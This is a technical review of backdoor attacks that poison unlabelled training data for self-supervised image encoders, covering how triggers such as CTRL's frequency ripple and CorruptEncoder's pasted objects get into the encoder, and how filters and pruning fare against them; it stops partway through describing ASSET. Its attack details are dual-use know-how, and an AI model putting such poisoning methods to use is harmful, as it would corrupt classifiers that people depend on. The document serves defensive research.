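# Defences that stop backdoors from forming during self-supervised image pretraining

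## How a backdoor forms while an image encoder trains without labels

In self-supervised pretraining, a neural network learns from unlabelled images. The network, called an encoder, learns to turn each image into a vector, called an embedding, by solving a task made from the images themselves. Someone who later wants to recognise dog breeds or road signs adds a small classifier to the finished encoder and trains that classifier on a modest labelled set. Because pretraining needs no labels, its images can come straight from the public web, in numbers too large for anyone to check by hand.

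An attacker can exploit this by adding a pattern, the trigger, to a small share of the training images. The trained encoder still gives ordinary images ordinary embeddings, but it tends to give any image with the trigger an embedding like those of one class the attacker has chosen, the target class. A classifier built on the encoder then assigns the image to that class, even if the classifier's owner has checked every labelled image. Defenders have tried to stop the backdoor before the encoder is finished by filtering suspicious images out of the training set, repairing the encoder partway through training, and changing the random alterations (augmentations) that training applies to each image. These defences all rely on some idea of how the trigger gets into the encoder, a process that begins with the training objective.

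### Two views of one image

SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, three training methods that recur throughout the attack experiments, all make two randomly altered views of each image, such as a dog's head with the colours shifted and the dog's back in grey. They then train the encoder to give the two views similar embeddings. With only this objective, the encoder could give every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid it.

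SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, avoids it by comparison with other images. From a batch of $N$ images it makes $2N$ views, by cropping a random region and resizing it, distorting the colours and applying Gaussian blur. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps the embedding to a vector $z$ on which the loss acts. For views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

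$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. This is a form of what the literature calls the InfoNCE loss. It amounts to a multiple-choice question: given view $i$, which of the remaining $2N-1$ views comes from the same image? The loss falls when the partners move together and when the $2(N-1)$ views of other images, the negatives, move away. At the end the projection head goes in the bin and the encoder stays.

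The loss doesn't specify which features the encoder should use to match two views of the same image. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, and colour histograms alone are enough to tell many images apart. Chen and colleagues therefore conjectured that an encoder trained on crops without colour distortion may match them by colour and learn little about objects. Accuracy did improve a great deal when they combined cropping with colour distortion. A trigger offers a similar shortcut, but an attacker has added it deliberately.

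More negatives make the multiple-choice question harder, and SimCLR gets them from big batches. With 8,192 images in a batch, each pair faces 16,382 negatives, which takes a lot of hardware. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, had already found a cheaper supply. Their method, MoCo, keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches and uses those as the negatives; each new batch joins the queue and the oldest leaves. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's. The difficulty is that the encoder keeps changing, so embeddings from different moments are not quite comparable. MoCo therefore computes the queue with a second encoder, whose parameters $\theta_k$ trail behind those of the main encoder, $\theta_q$:

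$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q, \qquad m = 0.999$$

Gradient descent updates only $\theta_q$. Attack papers mostly use MoCo v2, a later revision.

BYOL does without negatives altogether. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, train one network, the online network, to predict the output of another, the target network, on the other view. (This "target" has nothing to do with the attacker's target class.) The online network has an extra component at its end, the predictor $q$. If $z$ is the online network's vector for the first view and $z'$ the target network's vector for the second, the loss is

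$$\mathcal{L} = 2 - 2\,\frac{\langle q(z), z' \rangle}{\lVert q(z)\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

which is zero when the prediction points in the same direction as $z'$. As in MoCo, gradient descent changes only one of the networks and the other follows as a slow moving average. A constant output would satisfy this loss perfectly. Grill and colleagues did not see that happen in their experiments, and their hypothesis is that the predictor and the slow-moving target together keep the encoder away from it. For backdoors the interesting thing about BYOL is that its loss only pulls views together, so an attack that succeeds against it cannot depend on negatives.

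All three groups evaluate an encoder by freezing it, training a linear classifier on its embeddings of labelled images, and measuring the classifier's accuracy.

### The attacker's position

The attacker can only add images to the unlabelled training set. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who posts altered images on public websites and waits for a scraping script to collect some of them. The attacker need not know the encoder's architecture, the optimiser or the training settings. Pretraining uses no labels, and the labelled images that later train the classifier are clean; Saha and colleagues kept them separate from the poisoned ones. The attacker also wants accuracy on ordinary images to stay the same, because a drop would lead the owner to investigate.

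This is plausible because, as Saha and colleagues point out, inspecting an unlabelled collection by hand costs about as much as annotating it, the expense that self-supervised pretraining was meant to save. They give the example of SEER, an encoder trained on a billion random Instagram images, and are confident that nobody has inspected those images.

A stronger attacker trains the encoder and publishes the weights. Some attacks in the literature work this way. The victim can't defend against them by cleaning the training set, because the victim never had it.

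### A coloured square on half a class

Saha and colleagues gave the first demonstration, using a coloured square of 50 by 50 pixels as the trigger. They worked with ImageNet-100, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection with 100 classes of about 1,300 images each. They pasted the square at a random place on half the images in one target class, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. After pretraining, they fitted a linear classifier on 1% of the labelled data and tested it on validation images with the same square pasted on.

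They repeated this for ten pairs of target class and trigger. Out of 4,950 triggered validation images from other classes, the classifier wrongly assigned an average of 15 to the target class when the BYOL encoder was trained on clean data, and 1,442 when it was trained on poisoned data. Clean accuracy (ACC), the classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger, did not fall. It was 60.0% with clean training data and 61.6% with poisoned data. Most later papers report an attack success rate (ASR) instead of a count. The ASR is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class, which is roughly 29% here.

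The counts varied widely around the average. For BYOL, the count was 289 when the target class was "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 when it was "gas mask". When a defence is tested on only one class and one trigger, much of its result may be due to that choice.

### Why pulling two views together binds the trigger to the class

It is not obvious why an encoder would learn to associate a coloured square with Rottweilers when its loss only compares views of the same image. Saha and colleagues favour an explanation with several steps.

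1. A poisoned photograph shows a Rottweiler and the square, and in many pairs of views the square survives in both.
2. The loss falls when the two embeddings agree. The dog looks different from one view to the next, a muzzle here and a flank there, while the square hardly changes. Detecting the square is therefore an easy way to lower the loss, and the encoder becomes good at it.
3. In the training set the square never appears without a Rottweiler. The encoder comes to treat it as part of what Rottweiler pictures look like, and the features of the two end up close together.
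4. The classifier, trained on clean labelled dogs, assigns that whole region of the embedding space to "Rottweiler". A photograph of an ambulance with the square on it lands in the region too, because the response to the square outweighs the response to the ambulance.

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tested the first step with a controlled experiment, and the result contradicted their earlier explanation. In a previous draft, they had proposed that random cropping sometimes leaves the square in one view and only the dog in the other, and that matching these views teaches the encoder to associate the square with dogs. For the final version, they recreated this situation by feeding the poisoned image to one branch of MoCo v2 and the clean original to the other, so that the trigger never appeared in both views. The number of triggered images assigned to the target class fell from 461 to 52, compared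 with 23 for a clean encoder. When they also added images from random classes with the square in both views, to help the encoder learn to recognise it, the count was 47. They ran this test only on MoCo v2 and qualified their conclusion with "probably". However, the attack is also far weaker on older pretraining tasks that do not pair views, as we would expect if their explanation is right.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, put a similar idea into algebra. Suppose that the embedding of a triggered image $x_*$ is a mixture of the embedding of the clean image $x$ and that of the trigger $r$, so that $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$ for some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Write a plus sign for the second view. The similarity that training tries to raise is then

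$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big)$$

The first term matches the dog with the dog, and the second matches the trigger with the trigger. The last term matches the trigger with the dog, and increasing that term creates the backdoor. The paper states that the mixture assumption holds only approximately.

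The algebra does not fully explain the controlled test. If the trigger is removed from the second view, the product becomes $(1-\alpha) f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha f(r)^\top f(x^+)$, which still contains a term that matches trigger with dog but no longer matches trigger with trigger. Without that match, representing the square does little to raise the similarity, and training can raise it instead by making $\alpha$ small. This would account for the drop from 461 to 52. The follow-up with random classes is harder to interpret, because representing the square did help to raise the similarity there, but the square appeared on everything from ambulances to geese.

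Li and colleagues tested a consequence of their analysis. If the backdoor consists of triggered images being embedded among target-class images, then a trigger that is too strong should dominate the embedding and make the triggered images form a separate group. They gradually strengthened the trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the share of each triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours that came from the target class. This share rose from zero to 100% and then fell back to zero, and the ASR followed the same curve with some delay. In an ordinary supervised model, where poisoned labels tie the trigger directly to the class, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there. This is good evidence that the two kinds of backdoor work differently, a difference that helps explain why defences built for supervised learning do not carry over easily.

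### A trigger that cropping cannot remove

If the trigger has to survive in both views, a small square is a poor choice, because a random crop may miss it or cut it in half. CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, spreads the trigger over the whole image instead. It converts the image to a colour space that separates brightness from colour, then alters the two colour channels, where the human eye is least sensitive to change. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each channel as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. CTRL strengthens two chosen frequencies, then reverses both conversions. This leaves a faint ripple that repeats across the image, so nearly any crop contains some of it, but a person sees nothing odd. The attacker adds the ripple to images of the target class, as before. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, the ripple can be stronger than it was in training, and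 by default it has twice the magnitude.

On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and 1% of the training set poisoned, CTRL reached an ASR of 85.3% at an ACC of 80.5%. Li and colleagues also tested the patch attack at the same ratio, and it reached an ASR of 33.2%. When they always put the patch in the lower right corner, where crops often remove it, the ASR dropped to 10.5%, about chance level for ten classes. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on whether the trigger survives augmentation, and so on which augmentations are used. Li and colleagues used crops, flips, colour changes and random greyscale, but left out the Gaussian blur in SimCLR's standard recipe.

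### An object and a trigger in one background

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, think the patch attack is weak for a different reason: both views of a patched Rottweiler come from the same picture, which only loosely connects the trigger to the class in general. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, cuts an object of the target class out of a photograph and pastes it into an unrelated background image, with the trigger beside it. The layout makes it likely that one random crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger. To match those two views, the encoder has to give the trigger alone the embedding of a Rottweiler.

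CorruptEncoder needs as few as three pictures of the target class, while the other two attacks use hundreds. Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with MoCo v2 and found an ASR of 96.2% for CorruptEncoder, 28.8% for CTRL and 5.5% for the patch. They ran the other two attacks themselves, so the exact gaps may not be reliable, but Li and colleagues also found that both the patch and their own CTRL were much weaker on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10.

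CorruptEncoder relies on pairs in which only one view has the trigger. Saha and colleagues had found that such pairs produce almost no backdoor, but in their controlled test the view with the square also showed the dog, so the encoder could match the views on the dog and disregard the square. In a CorruptEncoder pair, the view with the trigger has little else that the encoder can match to the other view, apart from some shared background. If this explanation is right, a trigger can enter an encoder by two routes, and a defence that blocks one may leave the other open.

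### Poison ratios and filter rates

Papers report the number of poisoned images either as a share of the whole training set, called the poison ratio, or as a share of the target class, called the in-class ratio. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. An attacker who poisons half of one class alters 2,500 images, which is an in-class ratio of 50% and a poison ratio of 5%. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes, so half of one class is a poison ratio of 0.5%. Saha and colleagues switched from the in-class ratio to the poison ratio between their draft and final version, so an injection rate of "0.50" in the draft and one of "0.5%" in the final version both mean about 650 images.

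Reducing the number of poisoned images weakens a backdoor more than proportionally. When Saha and colleagues poisoned the entire target class with MoCo v2, the classifier assigned 1,683 triggered images to that class. When they poisoned half the class, it assigned 461, and at a poison ratio of 0.05%, or about 65 images, the number was almost the same as for a clean encoder. CTRL also weakens with fewer poisoned images, but its ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR was still close to 50% at a poison ratio of 0.5%.

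A defence that filters the training set can also be judged by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean images it flags. For example, a hypothetical filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, applied to a CIFAR-10 training set with 2,500 poisoned images, would remove 2,250 poisoned images and 2,375 clean ones. The remaining 250 poisoned images would make up slightly more than 0.5% of the filtered set, which may well be enough for CTRL to work. Because a filter with a high TPR can still leave a working backdoor, the ACC and ASR of an encoder trained on the filtered set are a better measure of the defence than TPR and FPR.

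Filters designed for supervised learning work poorly here. Li and colleagues tested SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in the embeddings. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, its true positive rate was 97% for a patch trigger in a supervised model but 28% for CTRL. This is expected if the backdoor places triggered images among clean images of the target class, since SCAn relies on the two groups being separate.

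### Where a defender can act

A defender can act at four stages. Before pretraining, they can search the dataset for poisoned images and discard them. During pretraining, they can change the augmentations or the loss so that the encoder does not learn the trigger, or stop partway to look for a backdoor and remove it. After pretraining, they can inspect or replace the finished encoder. Saha and colleagues tried replacement by training a fresh encoder to imitate the backdoored one on clean images only. With a clean quarter of ImageNet-100, this cut the number of triggered images assigned to the target class from 1,683 to 38, but ACC fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the set, ACC fell to 32.1%. Finally, when the classifier is in use, the defender can screen each incoming image. The first two stages require access to the training set or the training run, so a person who downloads an encoder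 can use only the last two.

Two recent methods belong to that last stage. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's embedding of an incoming image with embeddings from trusted public encoders, and treats disagreement as a sign of a trigger. It can also move the suspect embedding back towards what the trusted encoders imply. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) adapts an image generator to rebuild a picture from the embedding alone. A mismatch, such as a photograph of an ambulance rebuilt as a dog, indicates a problem with the input. Both methods are meant for people who receive a finished encoder and cannot retrain it, and neither removes the backdoor.

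## Looking for poisoned images by low loss or dense clusters

To search an unlabelled training set for poisoned images before using it, a defender can start from filters built for labelled data. Those filters mostly rely on two signals. A supervised classifier learns poisoned images unusually fast, so their training loss drops early, and it tends to give them embeddings that are separate from the rest of their class. Both signals depend partly on the labels, and both are much weaker in tests without labels.

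### Loss that falls too fast

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained an ordinary classifier on each version, and tracked the average loss of poisoned and clean images separately. The poisoned loss fell much faster in every case, and for six of the nine attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). This is not very surprising, because every poisoned image repeats the single rule "this pattern means class 0", whereas recognising cats in general takes a lot of learning.

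The obvious filter would discard whatever has a low loss after a few epochs. Li, Koren and colleagues found that this does not work well. The average hides some poisoned images whose loss stays high, and for the strongest attacks 50 or 100 survivors are enough. If the defender waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too. Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore changes the loss during the first 20 of 100 epochs so that the gap stays open. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss of one image, ABL minimises

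$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Training proceeds as usual while an image's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, but below it the sign of the gradient flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images therefore stays around 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that it drops below the threshold anyway. ABL then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, it trains normally on the other 99% and raises the loss on the isolated images, so that the classifier unlearns the link between trigger and label.

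In labelled training, this cut the average ASR over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy relative to the undefended model. Even when a patch attack had poisoned half the training set, the isolated 1% was enough to reduce the ASR to 5.0%. But the unlearning step needs labels, so only the isolation step carries over to training without them.

### Odd groups among the embeddings

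The other family of filters trains a model on the suspect data and inspects the embeddings. Activation clustering splits each class's embeddings into two clusters. A class that splits unusually cleanly is the suspected target class, and its smaller cluster is the suspected poison. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the class. Spectral signatures and its successor Spectre use singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and flag the images that lie far out along it. Beatrix uses a Gram matrix to record which features are active together, and flags images with unusual combinations.

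Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) adapted these filters to unlabelled data in *ASSET* as baselines for their own detection method. For the spectral methods, they replaced the supervised model with a self-supervised encoder. Beatrix and activation clustering normally work class by class, so they ran both on the whole training set at once. For ABL, they replaced the classification loss with the self-supervised method's loss. They left out two other filters, STRIP and confusion training, because these need labels.

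Pan and colleagues tested the filters using SimCLR on CIFAR-10 against three attacks: a checkerboard patch, the coloured square, and CTRL with its ripple trigger. After applying each filter, they trained a new encoder on the remaining images.

| Filter | TPR, checkerboard | TPR, square | TPR, CTRL | FPR, CTRL | ASR of CTRL afterwards | ACC afterwards (CTRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 81.4% | 85.3% |
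| Spectral signatures | 0.08% | 0.44% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 81.3% | 85.2% |
| Spectre | 0.64% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| ABL | 5.8% | 6.2% | 20.2% | 1.3% | 46.6% | 85.3% |
| Activation clustering | 6.7% | 9.9% | 36.8% | 21.3% | 36.5% | 78.6% |
| Beatrix | 0.88% | 2.8% | 73.4% | 2.8% | 16.8% | 85.0% |

The average true positive rate over the three attacks was around 1% for the two spectral methods, 10.7% for ABL, 17.8% for activation clustering and 25.7% for Beatrix. ASSET reduced CTRL's attack success rate to 2.5%.

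The averages slightly understate what the filters can do, because the two patch attacks hardly worked even without a filter. The unfiltered classifier assigned 404 triggered test images to the target class for the checkerboard and 435 for the square, compared with 79 when there was no poisoning. As Pan and colleagues point out, a filter has little to find when the encoder barely responds to the trigger. Of the three attacks, only CTRL tests the filters against a strong backdoor. Even its undefended ASR with SimCLR is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives it as 61.4%, not 81.4%. If the lower figure is right, ABL achieved rather less than it seems.

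CTRL poisoned 500 images, and the reported rates imply that ABL flagged about 750, or 1.5% of the training set. Flagging 750 images at random would catch about 1.5% of the poison, so a TPR of 20.2% means that low loss carried some information about CTRL, though far too little. Low loss carried no information about the patches. In that case the attackers had poisoned 2,500 images, half the target class, and ABL flagged about 3,750. It caught about 6% of the poison, while random flagging would have caught 7.5%.

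Spectral signatures found only 2 of the 2,500 checkerboard images, while random flagging would have found nearly 190. The poisoned images had some of the lowest outlier scores in the dataset.

Activation clustering probably failed because it was splitting all ten classes into two groups. The natural split is between kinds of object, so the smaller group is mostly clean images. That would explain why the method discarded more than a fifth of the clean images and accuracy fell by almost seven points.

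### Why a learned trigger does not lower the loss much

The InfoNCE loss of a poisoned image depends partly on the other images in its batch, some of which carry the same trigger. In a labelled classifier, the loss depends only on the image and its label.

A made-up example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Take a batch of 512 images and a temperature of 0.5. Each view then has one partner and 1,022 negatives. Suppose that a clean view has similarity 0.95 to its partner and 0.1 to every negative. Its loss is

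$$-\log\frac{e^{0.95/0.5}}{e^{0.95/0.5}+1022\,e^{0.1/0.5}}\approx 5.23$$

Now take a poisoned view with the same similarity to its partner. At a poison ratio of 1%, the batch should contain about five other poisoned images, which supply ten negatives. If the encoder has learned the trigger, those ten look much like the view itself, say with similarity 0.9:

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.95/0.5}}{e^{0.95/0.5}+10\,e^{0.9/0.5}+1012\,e^{0.1/0.5}}\approx 5.27$$

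The poisoned view has a slightly higher loss than the clean one. The trigger makes the view's partner easier to recognise, but it also puts ten near-copies of that partner among the wrong answers. Even if the poisoned view matches its partner perfectly, with similarity 1, its loss only falls to about 5.17. A clean view with awkward crops and a partner similarity of 0.8 has a loss of about 5.53, so ordinary variation among clean images affects the loss several times more than the trigger does.

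This argument does not apply to BYOL, which has no negatives, so other poisoned images in the batch do not add to a poisoned pair's loss. A clean pair with a cosine similarity of 0.95 has a BYOL loss of 0.10, while a poisoned pair whose similarity the trigger has raised to 0.99 has a loss of 0.02. On this reasoning alone, low loss should be a usable signal under BYOL.

Measurements suggest that self-supervised models do not learn poisoned images much faster than clean ones. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), from the group that created CTRL, compared supervised and self-supervised backdoors in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They put the same triggers, a patch and the ripple, on images of the target class, poisoned 1% of the training set, and trained both kinds of model to similar accuracy. In the supervised models, the loss fell much faster on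 poisoned images than on clean ones. With SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, the two losses fell at about the same pace on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, though the poisoned loss was slightly lower on the two harder datasets. The pattern also held for SimCLR with three other network architectures.

Negatives therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Li, Pang and colleagues propose that a self-supervised encoder has to learn both the trigger and the original content of a poisoned image. The trigger links the poisoned images to one another, but only the dog links them to the other Rottweilers, and the dog takes as long to learn as it does in a clean photograph. To check this, they estimated the mutual information between the embeddings of an image with and without the trigger, which indicates how much of the original content survives. In supervised models, strengthening the trigger quickly reduced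 the mutual information to its minimum and the attack still worked, so it did not depend on the dog. In the self-supervised encoders, the mutual information fell gradually, and the ASR peaked while part of the content remained. This explanation also covers BYOL, but the evidence comes from varying the trigger strength, so it is not direct evidence about the speed of learning.

They also ran ABL's isolation step on both supervised and self-supervised models. An absolute threshold of 0.5 means little when the loss is around 5, so they set $\gamma$ at the same relative position between the initial and final loss. With the ripple trigger on CIFAR-10, isolating 1% of the images caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised case and 2.4% in the self-supervised case. In the self-supervised case, isolating 10% caught 56.0%, and isolating 20% caught 63.6%.

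Those last figures are well above chance, so poisoned images tend to have low loss. But the images with the very lowest losses are clean, and discarding the 20% of the dataset with the lowest loss still leaves about 180 of the 500 poisoned images. For a patch trigger, isolating 20% caught only 43.6% of the poisoned images.

### Self-supervised training as a defence

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed a well-known defence that assumed training without labels would keep backdoors out. Their three-stage method was designed for labelled datasets in which the attacker adds a trigger and usually changes the label.

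1. Remove all the labels and train an encoder with SimCLR.
2. Freeze the encoder, put the labels back, and train a small classifier on its embeddings. Keep the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss and remove the others.
3. Fine-tune the whole network on this mixture of labelled and unlabelled images.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR of BadNets, a patch attack with false labels, from 100% to 0.96%, while ACC fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. Most of the protection came from the first stage. When Huang and colleagues used a supervised encoder in that stage and left the rest unchanged, the ASR was 100% again. With only the SimCLR encoder and a plain classifier on top, the ASR was 5.2%, but ACC was only 82.3%.

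The defence assumes that SimCLR's strong augmentations damage the trigger too badly for the encoder to learn it. That assumption fails when an attacker designs the poison for unlabelled training. CTRL, for example, uses a ripple as its trigger because the ripple survives cropping and recolouring. Defenders also cannot expect a poisoned image to end up near images of its true class and far from the target class, because in these attacks the two classes are the same.

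The second point alone would not defeat the defence. Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that puts its trigger only on correctly labelled images of the target class, and their defence kept the ASR below 1%. That trigger was a tiny patch, which augmentation can remove.

Huang and colleagues knew of the attacks on self-supervised learning but set them aside because, they argued, such attackers must control other parts of training, such as the loss. Some attacks require this, but in the coloured-square attack the attacker only adds images.

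Li, Pang and colleagues later tested whether the filtering stage could still make the method work. They trained a classifier on a backdoored encoder and compared its confidence on poisoned images and on clean images of the target class. The confidence levels were similar, with less variation among the poisoned images, so no confidence threshold would separate the two groups. This experiment covered only the filtering stage, not the complete defence with its final fine-tuning, but by that point the encoder already contains the backdoor that the first stage was supposed to prevent.

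### Overlapping with the target class, and dense

Filters that look for separate groups have a similar problem, because self-supervised encoders can mix poisoned images with clean images of the target class. Li, Pang and colleagues measured this mixing using 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which they treated as a separate class. They found the nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 other clean target-class images in the embedding space and recorded the neighbours' classes. In supervised models, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of any unrelated class, but in self-supervised encoders they were far more common. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, they made up around 31% of the neighbours, about the same share as clean images of the target class.

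Several defences fail as one would expect from this. Li, Pang and colleagues gave activation clustering the true labels, a more generous test than the ASSET paper's, and it still failed to identify the target class. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the supervised backdoor, but in the self-supervised encoder accuracy and attack success rate fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only after nearly all the neurons were removed.

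At a false positive rate of 2%, the statistical filter SCAn caught 68% of the ripple images in a supervised model and 28% in a self-supervised one. The drop was much smaller for the patch, from 85.5% to 76.7%. Both self-supervised training and the ripple therefore made poisoned images harder to detect.

In the same paper, however, Li, Pang and colleagues report that triggered images form a cluster much denser than any clean class. They measured the average distance between pairs of images in a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and normalised the results. The value was 0.0 for triggered images and at least 0.56 within every clean class. (The zero presumably marks the smallest average on the scale, and does not mean that the embeddings coincide.)

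This finding and the overlap can both hold because the two measurements start from different images. The neighbour test looks at the images nearest to a clean Rottweiler, while the distance test measures how close a poisoned Rottweiler is to the other poisoned ones. Both results would occur if the poisoned images formed a tight cluster inside, or at the edge of, a looser cluster of clean Rottweilers. Density can also inflate the overlap score. If the poisoned cluster lies close to a clean image, nearly all of its members do, and they can fill that image's whole list of neighbours. A share of 31% might therefore mean that some clean images have mostly poisoned neighbours while others have none.

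This picture also fits the strange result for spectral signatures. That method looks for images far from the rest, and a compact group within the cloud need not be far from anything. The picture fits the loss calculation too, because the high similarity among poisoned images that cancels the trigger's benefit under InfoNCE also makes them a dense cluster. But it contradicts Huang and colleagues, who thought it would be very difficult to make poisoned images cluster under self-supervised training. They had tried to optimise a trigger to do this, and the resulting attack failed against their defence.

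### Removing the densest cluster and training again

If the poisoned images form dense clusters, the defender can look for those clusters directly. Li, Pang and colleagues train an encoder on the suspect data, cluster its embeddings of all the training images, discard the densest clusters, and train a new encoder on the rest. This needs no labels or trusted images, but it takes two complete training runs, the first on poisoned data to obtain the embeddings.

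Their main clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, has two settings. The radius $\varepsilon$ determines how close two embeddings must be to count as neighbours, and $N_{\min}$ is the number of images needed to form a cluster. To choose $\varepsilon$, they plotted each image's average distance to its $N_{\min}$ nearest neighbours in ascending order and used the value where the curve bends most sharply, which was 0.3. They tried two values of $N_{\min}$ with SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

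| Poison ratio | $N_{\min}$ | TPR | FPR | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining | ACC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | about 100 | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% | 78.1% |

Without a defence, CTRL's trigger had an attack success rate of 98.3% at a poison ratio of 1%, and the model's accuracy was 82.1%. The filter does well for a method that uses no trusted data. In the best row, it brings the attack success rate close to the 10% expected by chance, with a loss of about two points of accuracy and 5,000 clean images.

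$N_{\min}$ is hard to set. At 100, the filter has a better false positive rate but leaves a working backdoor, and a defender who does not know how many images the attacker poisoned has no obvious way to choose between the two settings. The last row is also puzzling. Even with a TPR of 97.8%, the 55 poisoned images that survived produced a stronger backdoor than 100 survivors did at the lower poison ratio. This may be noise, since the paper gives one figure per setting and no spread between runs, or the survivors may differ in some way that makes them more potent.

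OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that depends less on its settings, did better as a filter. At a poison ratio of 1%, it caught all but two of the poisoned images (99.6%) and flagged no clean ones. It took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN. That is manageable for CIFAR-10, but the dataset has only 50,000 small images, and Li, Pang and colleagues see the running time as something to improve. They don't report ASR or ACC for an encoder retrained after OPTICS filtering.

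All these results come from SimCLR on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about the filter could vary the trigger from image to image so that the poisoned images cluster less tightly, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. The paper includes no test of such an attack.

For poison that goes undetected, Li, Pang and colleagues tried repairing the trained encoder with channel Lipschitzness-based pruning. This method uses only the weights to estimate how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input. Channels that react sharply to a trigger should have high values. In each layer, the method removes every channel whose value exceeds $\mu + u\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the layer's mean and $\sigma$ is presumably its standard deviation, as is usual in such rules. With $u = 2.4$, pruning reduced the ASR to 14.3%, with an ACC of 80.4%.

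Here too, $u$ must be chosen carefully. Values from 2.2 to 3.0 worked for the self-supervised encoder, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a supervised model. Li, Pang and colleagues pick $u$ at the bend in a plot of ACC against $u$, so choosing the pruning strength requires labelled images, even though the pruning itself uses no data.

Pruning can make up for a badly chosen filter. The encoder had an attack success rate of 43.8% after DBSCAN filtering, and pruning reduced this to 12.6%, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to about 79.6%.

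## ASSET: separating poisoned images with two opposing losses

The filters adapted from supervised learning rely on differences between poisoned and clean images in a trained encoder, but after self-supervised training those differences are often too small. ASSET (Active Separation via Offset) deliberately creates a difference. The defender trains a second network, the detector, so that a certain loss is low on clean images and high on poisoned ones, then discards the high-loss images.

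Pan and colleagues' method needs a clean base set, a small set of images that the defender trusts to be free of poison. In most of their experiments, this set has 1,000 unlabelled images. They also assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the training set. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pretrain an encoder on the suspect images in the usual way. This encoder may well contain the backdoor, and the defender uses it only as a tool.
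2. Train the detector. One step lowers its loss on base images, and the next raises its loss on images from the suspect set. A small helper network, which works on the encoder's embeddings, chooses the images for the second step.
3. Compute the detector's loss on every training image and discard the images above a cut-off.
4. Pretrain a new encoder on what remains.

### Lowering a loss on trusted images and raising it on the others

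For each image $x$ the detector produces $k$ numbers, called logits. In an ordinary classifier each logit belongs to a class, but here only their spread matters. If $f(x)_i$ is the $i$-th logit and $\overline{f(x)}$ the mean of all $k$, the loss is their variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(f(x)_i - \overline{f(x)}\Big)^2$$

Ten equal logits have a loss of zero. If one logit is 5 and the other nine are 0, the mean is 0.5 and the loss is 2.25.

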